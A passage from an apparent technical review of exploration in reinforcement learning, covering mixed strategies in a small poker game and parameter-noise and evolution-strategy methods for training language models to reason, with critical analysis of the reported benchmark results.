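AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of players on the official European ladder. It is hard to say how much the sampled strategy contributed, because the system had three other ingredients. The network first learned to imitate human games, and it was far weaker without human data in the team's ablations. It trained for weeks on many chips. It also played against a league of other agents, some of them trained only to find its weaknesses, so that it would not forget how to beat old strategies while learning new ones. The design is good evidence that a sampled plan lets an agent practise behaviour that step-by-step noise would almost never produce, but it offers less support for the idea that an agent can invent such plans by itself.

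### When the opponent must not know

In StarCraft and poker, players hide information from each other, and a predictable player reveals it. A small poker game lets us calculate exactly how much a player loses by being predictable. Two players each put one chip in the pot. The first draws a strong or a weak card with equal probability, and only she sees it. With a strong card, she always bets another chip. With a weak card, she can check, which ends the hand and loses her one chip, or bluff by betting another chip. After a bet, the second player can fold or call by adding a chip.

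If she never bluffs, he learns to fold whenever she bets, so she wins one chip with strong cards and loses one with weak cards, averaging zero. If she always bluffs, he learns to call, and she wins or loses two chips, again averaging zero. If she bluffs with a third of her weak cards, calling and folding are equally good for him, and she wins a third of a chip per hand on average whatever he does, which no deterministic policy can guarantee her.

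This randomness is part of playing well, so she will still need it when she has nothing left to learn. She also has to keep randomising. Within one hand, it makes no difference whether she tosses a suitably weighted coin beforehand or when she sees the weak card, by the same reasoning as Kuhn's theorem. But if she draws "always bluff" or "never bluff" once and keeps it for 100 hands against someone who catches on after ten, she keeps her advantage for at most those ten hands and wins about 3 chips instead of 33. A commitment should therefore last no longer than the opponent needs to recognise it. AlphaStar keeps each strategy for one game, and its next opponent on the ladder has not seen the previous game.

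Policy-gradient methods have trouble learning such a mixture. If she bluffs too seldom, he learns to fold more. Bluffing then becomes profitable, so she bluffs more, he starts calling again, and the two policies can keep cycling. An entropy bonus damps the cycle by pulling both policies towards choosing each action equally often, but it also moves the point where they settle. If she always bets her strong cards, $\beta = 0.1$ leads her to bluff with 37% of her weak cards instead of 33%, and her winnings against the best reply fall from 0.333 to 0.316 per hand. With $\beta = 1$ she bluffs with 55% of them and wins only 0.226 against the best reply. So the designer wants enough entropy for the learning to settle and then less of it.

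In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) found that specialised algorithms failed to beat generic methods such as PPO over thousands of training runs. For years many researchers had assumed that ordinary self-play with policy gradients fails when information is hidden, and had built the specialised algorithms on ideas from game theory. The games tested were large enough to be difficult, and included a version of noughts and crosses in which the players cannot see each other's marks. The researchers compared the methods by exploitability, the amount that a perfect opponent who knows the policy could win from it, which they calculated exactly instead of estimating from matches.

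The kind of exploration needed in a corridor plays little part in the poker result. Every hand has a winner, so rewards are frequent, and the entropy term helps by adding stability and making the policy hard for opponents to predict. An entropy bonus can therefore do well at poker even if it does badly on deep-sea.

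## Evidence from long reasoning by language models

As in the corridor, training a language model to reason involves a choice between varying single actions and varying the policy. Each token is an action, a long answer is an episode, and the reward often comes only at the end. The model can sample each token from its own probabilities, as it normally does, or the training program can add noise to the weights and keep the noisy weights fixed while the model writes the whole answer.

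Unlike in most games, the model never returns to the same state within an answer, because the state is all the text so far. Parameter noise can make an answer coherent only if one random change has a similar effect in many passages, for example by making the model more likely to check its arithmetic. If its effects in different passages are unrelated, the model is like the corridor agent that draws a separate action for each cell.

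### GRPO and pass@k

Most of these experiments build on GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same question. If answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, usually 1 or 0, GRPO computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and applies the same $A_i$ to every token of the answer. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. This happens in 92% of groups when the model solves a problem 1% of the time, so exploration matters most on hard problems.

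Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. For a question that the model solves with probability $p$, it is $1-(1-p)^k$. Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. For example, a model that solves each question 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@32 of 99.9%. If training raises the solve rate to 90% on half the questions and lowers it to 0.1% on the other half, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@32 falls to 52%.

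A high pass@k is useful when something, such as tests for a computer program, can pick out the right answer. Guessing can also produce a high pass@k. Blind guessing gives a pass@16 of 99% on a multiple-choice question with four options, and a pass@256 of 23% on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

### Temperature keeps the ranking of tokens

The usual way to make a language model more random is to raise the temperature, the number that divides every token's score before the softmax. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and one draw of weight noise changes them to 1.4, 0.9 and 1.9.

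| Next token | Unchanged model | Temperature 2 | Noisy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 67% | 51% | 31% |
| "then" | 24% | 31% | 19% |
| "suppose" | 9% | 19% | 51% |

The last two columns contain the same three probabilities and so have the same entropy. But no temperature can make "suppose" the most likely token, or raise its probability above a third. If a proof needs "suppose" at ten points, the model at temperature 2 writes all ten about once in 20 million attempts. With the noisy weights, it does so about once in 900 attempts, provided the noise has the same effect at all ten points. However, most draws of the noise will not favour the right token.

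Raising the temperature also raises the probability of every unsuitable token. Suppose that at temperature 1, the best token at each step is almost certain and 100,000 unsuitable ones are each a trillionth as likely. A 2,000-token answer would then contain about 2 unsuitable tokens at temperature 1.5, and about 17 at 1.7.

### One draw for a whole training iteration

PSN-GRPO, the method in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (February 2026), draws Gaussian noise for the model's weights once at the start of each training iteration. The perturbed model answers 512 questions eight times each, so 4,096 answers share one draw. GRPO then updates the unperturbed weights. The noise worked best when added only to the MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately.

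Because one policy writes the answers and another learns from them, PSN-GRPO multiplies each token's term in the objective by a truncated importance weight,

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t)}{\pi_{\tilde\theta}(a_t)},\, 10\right).$$

This corrects only for the choice of each token, as PPO's one-step ratio does. With this correction, average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 74.3% to 76.9%.

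To set $\sigma$, a noise scheduler first has the unperturbed model write two trial answers to each question. If these are more alike, and the model more confident, than the running average, the scheduler raises $\sigma$ by 1%, and otherwise lowers it by 1%. Average pass@256 was 79.5% with the scheduler, 77.1% with fixed noise and 74.7% with plain GRPO. A version of the older adaptive rule by Plappert and colleagues, which adjusts the noise after each batch, reached only 75.1%. The paper attributes this to the delay, since the noise suited to one batch may not suit the next. But the new scheduler changes $\sigma$ by only 1% per batch and keeps it within 20% of its starting value, so it can hardly follow the difficulty of individual batches either.

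The main evidence for consistency within an answer is a comparison of PSN-GRPO with GRPO trained at higher temperatures. The table shows how far PSN-GRPO, at $\sigma = 0.004$, leads GRPO trained at its best temperature.

| Benchmark | Average answer length (tokens) | Lead at pass@64 (points) | Lead at pass@256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 23 | 738 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 923 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
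| AIME 25 | 1,030 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| AIME 24 | 1,978 | 0.6 | 8.9 |

The paper concludes that the benefit grows with the length of the answer. Coherent exploration would have this effect, but the table is weak evidence for the trend. On AMC 23 the temperature baseline already had a pass@256 of 99.9%, which left room for a gain of only 0.1 points. AIME 25 has longer answers than OlympiadBench, but the lead on it is smaller. At pass@64 the benchmark with the longest answers shows the smallest lead.

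The 8.9-point lead also depends on which result one uses. At this noise level, PSN-GRPO's pass@256 on AIME 24 is 81.6% in the comparison with temperature but 74.6% in the test of the scheduler, which would cut the lead to 1.9 points. AIME 24 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

The gain almost disappeared on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ lowered average pass@1 from 33.8% to 31.9% and raised average pass@256 from 72.0% to 72.5%. At pass@256, the two AIME benchmarks gained 2.7 and 3.7 points, and two others gained 1.2 and 0.3. The averages imply that the fifth benchmark, AMC 23, lost about 5 points.

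The paper also reports problems that the original model failed in all 300 attempts but the model trained with PSN-GRPO solved at least once, using approaches that did not appear in the original model's attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 300 tries on average will still fail 300 in a row 37% of the time, so the original model may already have been able to find some of these solutions, though rarely.

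### Several draws for one question

If all eight answers to a question come from the same perturbed policy, they are consistent with one another as well as within themselves. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (August 2026) tests whether that is a drawback. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the general name for this kind of training. The method, called 3PO, comes in three versions, each with 16 answers per question:

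- B3PO uses one draw of the weights for the whole batch of questions.
- M3PO uses four draws, each of which writes four answers to every question, and computes the advantages separately for each four.
- C3PO also uses four draws with four answers each, but computes the advantages over all 16 answers together.

Suppose one of four perturbed policies always solves a question and the other three never do. In M3PO, the four answers in each group have equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from the question. In C3PO, the group has 16 answers, and the 4 right ones each get an advantage of 1.73.

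3PO also learns how much noise to add to each weight. Its optimiser, IVON, estimates how sharply the loss curves around each weight and adds less noise where it curves more. With the settings for Olmo 3, the noise starts at a standard deviation of about 0.001. The table shows average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks, with standard errors.

| Method | Olmo 3 (7 billion weights) | Qwen2.5-Math (7 billion weights) |
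|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 42.99 ± 0.51 | 45.37 ± 0.35 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 42.44 ± 0.53 | 42.98 ± 0.34 |
| GRPO, temperature raised when entropy falls | 41.47 ± 0.54 | 45.78 ± 0.32 |
| B3PO | 42.73 ± 0.48 | 46.19 ± 0.37 |
| M3PO | 43.22 ± 0.49 | 46.39 ± 0.36 |
| C3PO | 44.04 ± 0.46 | 46.88 ± 0.38 |

On Olmo 3, a single draw per batch did no better than plain GRPO. C3PO beat GRPO by 1.05 points on that model, which is about one and a half standard errors of the difference if the errors are independent. On Qwen2.5-Math, its lead was nearly three standard errors. These standard errors come from repeated answers by one trained model, so they leave out the variation between training runs. In a separate test on Olmo 3 with three runs of each method, C3PO beat GRPO every time, by 0.89 points on average.

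The entropy bonus did worse than plain GRPO on both models. A coefficient five times larger made training collapse, another case of the instability that Rastogi and colleagues saw. During training, the bonus kept the answers readable but produced more wrong ones, while raising the temperature produced more answers with no result to check. M3PO and C3PO produced fewer wrong answers and fewer answers with no result to check than GRPO, and more often found a right answer where GRPO had found none.

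Two draws of the weights per question gave almost all the benefit of C3PO, and increasing this to 16 added little. An extreme version, which drew new weights for every answer and always chose the most likely token, was unstable. All the randomness in that version came from the weights, so sampling tokens was still useful.

C3PO also needs a stronger correction than PSN-GRPO. It computes an importance weight for the whole answer and discards the answer if the weight is below 0.5 or above 2. Without this step, the reward hardly rose.

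### Searching over all the weights

Evolution strategies can replace GRPO. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied them to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbations per iteration. Every model always chose its most likely token, so all the differences in score came from the weights.

The Countdown task is to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example $100 \times (6+3) + 50 = 950$. The table shows percent accuracy after the same number of training answers.

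| Model | Before training | Better of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |

Evolution strategies also outperformed PPO and GRPO on all three Llama models. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for evolution strategies on every model but tuned PPO and GRPO for each one. They attribute the result to drawing random parameter changes only once per answer, which gives a less noisy gradient estimate than sampling at every token.

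This is surprising given the bounds in the section on learning costs, which grow with the square of the number of weights. In *Hyper-ES*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in terms of geometry. In a space with a billion dimensions, even the best combination of 30 random directions is almost at right angles to the direction of steepest improvement, with a cosine of about 0.0002. Nearly all of each update is therefore irrelevant, and these irrelevant movements accumulate as a random walk away from the pretrained weights. Their method first runs GRPO for seven steps on each of several subsets of the data, then uses an evolution strategy only to decide how to mix the resulting weight changes. For the smallest model, this reduces the search to 960 numbers. The method beat plain GRPO by up to 1 point with about 10% fewer gradient steps.

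Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, confirmed the drift but found it did little harm. Evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. But most of the changes were small, and pass@1 stayed about the same as Ba and colleagues reset more and more of the small ones to zero, until few changes were left.

They also compared the two methods at equal computation, with 32 perturbations for evolution strategies and eight answers per question for GRPO. The table gives average pass@1 and then pass@32, in percent.

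| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO scored higher at pass@1 on all four models, while evolution strategies scored higher at pass@32. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), which Ba and colleagues cite as concurrent work, found the same pattern.

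Part of the gain at pass@32 may come from more varied guesses. The averages for the first three models include GPQA, a set of four-option science questions. Before training, the smallest model scored 21.4% on GPQA at pass@1, below the 25% expected from random guessing, and 94.4% at pass@32. Without GPQA and the other multiple-choice benchmark, evolution strategies still lead GRPO at pass@32 on these three models, by 1.1, 2.7 and 1.2 points. Their lead over the untrained model falls from 0.7 to 0.4 points on the smallest of the three and from 1.8 to 1.4 on Llama 3.2, but rises from 0.1 to 0.4 on the largest.

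Ba and colleagues attribute the pattern to the diversity of the perturbed models. If one model solves a question 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time, one answer from each will include a correct one 91% of the time. Two answers from a single model that solves it 50% of the time will include a correct one only 75% of the time. After training, however, the user has a single updated model, not the whole population. The proof that the advantage survives assumes that this model's success rates stay close to those of the better-scoring perturbed models taken together.

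### Good solutions close to the pretrained weights

A search with 30 perturbations could succeed if many small changes to a pretrained model improve it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how common such changes are. They define the solution density as the probability that a random perturbation raises the score $s$ by at least $m$:

$$\delta(m) = P\big[s(\theta + z) \ge s(\theta) + m\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

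with $\sigma = 0.001$. In Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, the density rose steadily with size. The helpful perturbations were mostly specialists, which improved one task and harmed others.

Their algorithm, RandOpt, tries several thousand random perturbations instead of making a sequence of updates. It keeps the 50 that score best on the training questions and has those 50 models vote on each new question. With the same training computation, it matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies in most tests. Keeping only the single best model worked much less well, and voting also helped the other methods, so the result does not show that one random draw can replace training. RandOpt failed on networks without pretraining and on GPT-2, a very small pretrained model.

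Some of RandOpt's improvement came from formatting answers correctly rather than from better reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 points of its gain on a 3-billion-weight model came from questions where the original model had the right number in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from correcting wrong numbers. Voting probably contributed to both, since RandOpt combined the votes of 50 models and the original was a single model. GRPO's gains also came largely from formatting.

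One draw of weight noise can, for example, fix the format of a model's answers. A small change that makes the model put its result in the right place will do so in almost every answer, so a search over weights finds it quickly. Such a fix could also explain part of the improvement on Countdown, where the smallest model's accuracy before training was 0.1%.

Ba and colleagues found indirect support for the effect of model size. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the training reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion weights, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion. On Countdown, though, evolution strategies' lead over the better of PPO and GRPO did not grow steadily with size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the lead was 14 points for the smallest model, 28 for the model with 3 billion weights and 12 for the one with 7 billion. The largest model started from the highest score, so it had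 less room to improve.

### Perturbed models that vote on the reward

Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, use weight noise to train a model when no checker is available to grade its answers. Their method, ESRL, creates 16 perturbed policies, each of which writes one answer to a question. It treats the most common result as correct and trains the unperturbed model to favour the answers that reached that result. It uses the same 16 policies for ten questions, then creates new ones around the updated model.

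Averaged over nine benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and medicine, ESRL raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 50.5% to 59.3%. TTRL, an earlier method that takes the vote among answers from a single policy, reached 54.8%, and plain evolution strategies reached 49.9%. Hao and colleagues attribute ESRL's gain to the variety of the perturbed policies, whose answers varied more than the unperturbed model's but still produced reliable majorities.

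Another of their experiments weakens that explanation. ESRL's objective is simpler than GRPO's and has no importance ratios. When Hao and colleagues kept the perturbed policies but used a GRPO-style objective, the average on the three mathematics benchmarks fell from 47.5% to 42.8%. This was no better than TTRL, which uses a single policy and averaged 43.0%. The extra gain may come from the simpler objective, or the importance ratios may have cancelled a real benefit from the noise. Training on answers from a single policy with the simpler objective would help distinguish these explanations.

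### Consistency, diversity or density

Each of these results has up to three possible explanations. Using one sampled policy for a whole answer may keep the answer coherent, sampling several policies may make the answers to a question differ in useful ways, or pretrained weights may have so many improvements nearby that any reasonable search finds some.

The best evidence favours diversity between answers. B3PO and C3PO both keep the weights fixed throughout each answer and use the same optimiser, but C3PO uses four draws of weight noise per question and scored 1.3 points higher on Olmo 3 and 0.7 higher on Qwen2.5-Math. C3PO also discards some answers, so the gain may not come only from the extra draws. A further control would keep the weights unchanged and vary the question, as Info-GRPO does with random seed numbers. If that gave the same gain with the same compute, weight noise would be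 only one of several ways to make answers differ.

The evidence that consistency within an answer helps is weaker, because the comparisons with temperature change two things at once. PSN-GRPO perturbs the weights and also holds the perturbation fixed. A direct test would keep the size of the weight noise constant and vary how often it is redrawn, as Raffin and colleagues did with robots. The noise could be redrawn every token, every 100 tokens or once per answer. If the gain remained when the noise was redrawn at every token, consistency could not be its cause. This outcome is quite possible, since noisy layers helped DQN on Atari even though the agent redrew the noise at every step.

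Density is easier to measure because a researcher can estimate $\delta(m)$ before training. If it explains the gains, models with a higher density should gain more from weight noise, even when the checker accepts any answer format. Density could also be a condition for the other two effects, because a perturbed model that writes nonsense gives neither coherent nor usefully different answers. In 3PO, raising the initial noise from about 0.001 to about 0.003 made C3PO collapse on Olmo 3. The distribution of noise across the weights also matters. In the same paper, replacing C3PO's learned noise with equal noise on every weight, at the same overall size, lowered the average to 42.12, slightly below plain GRPO.
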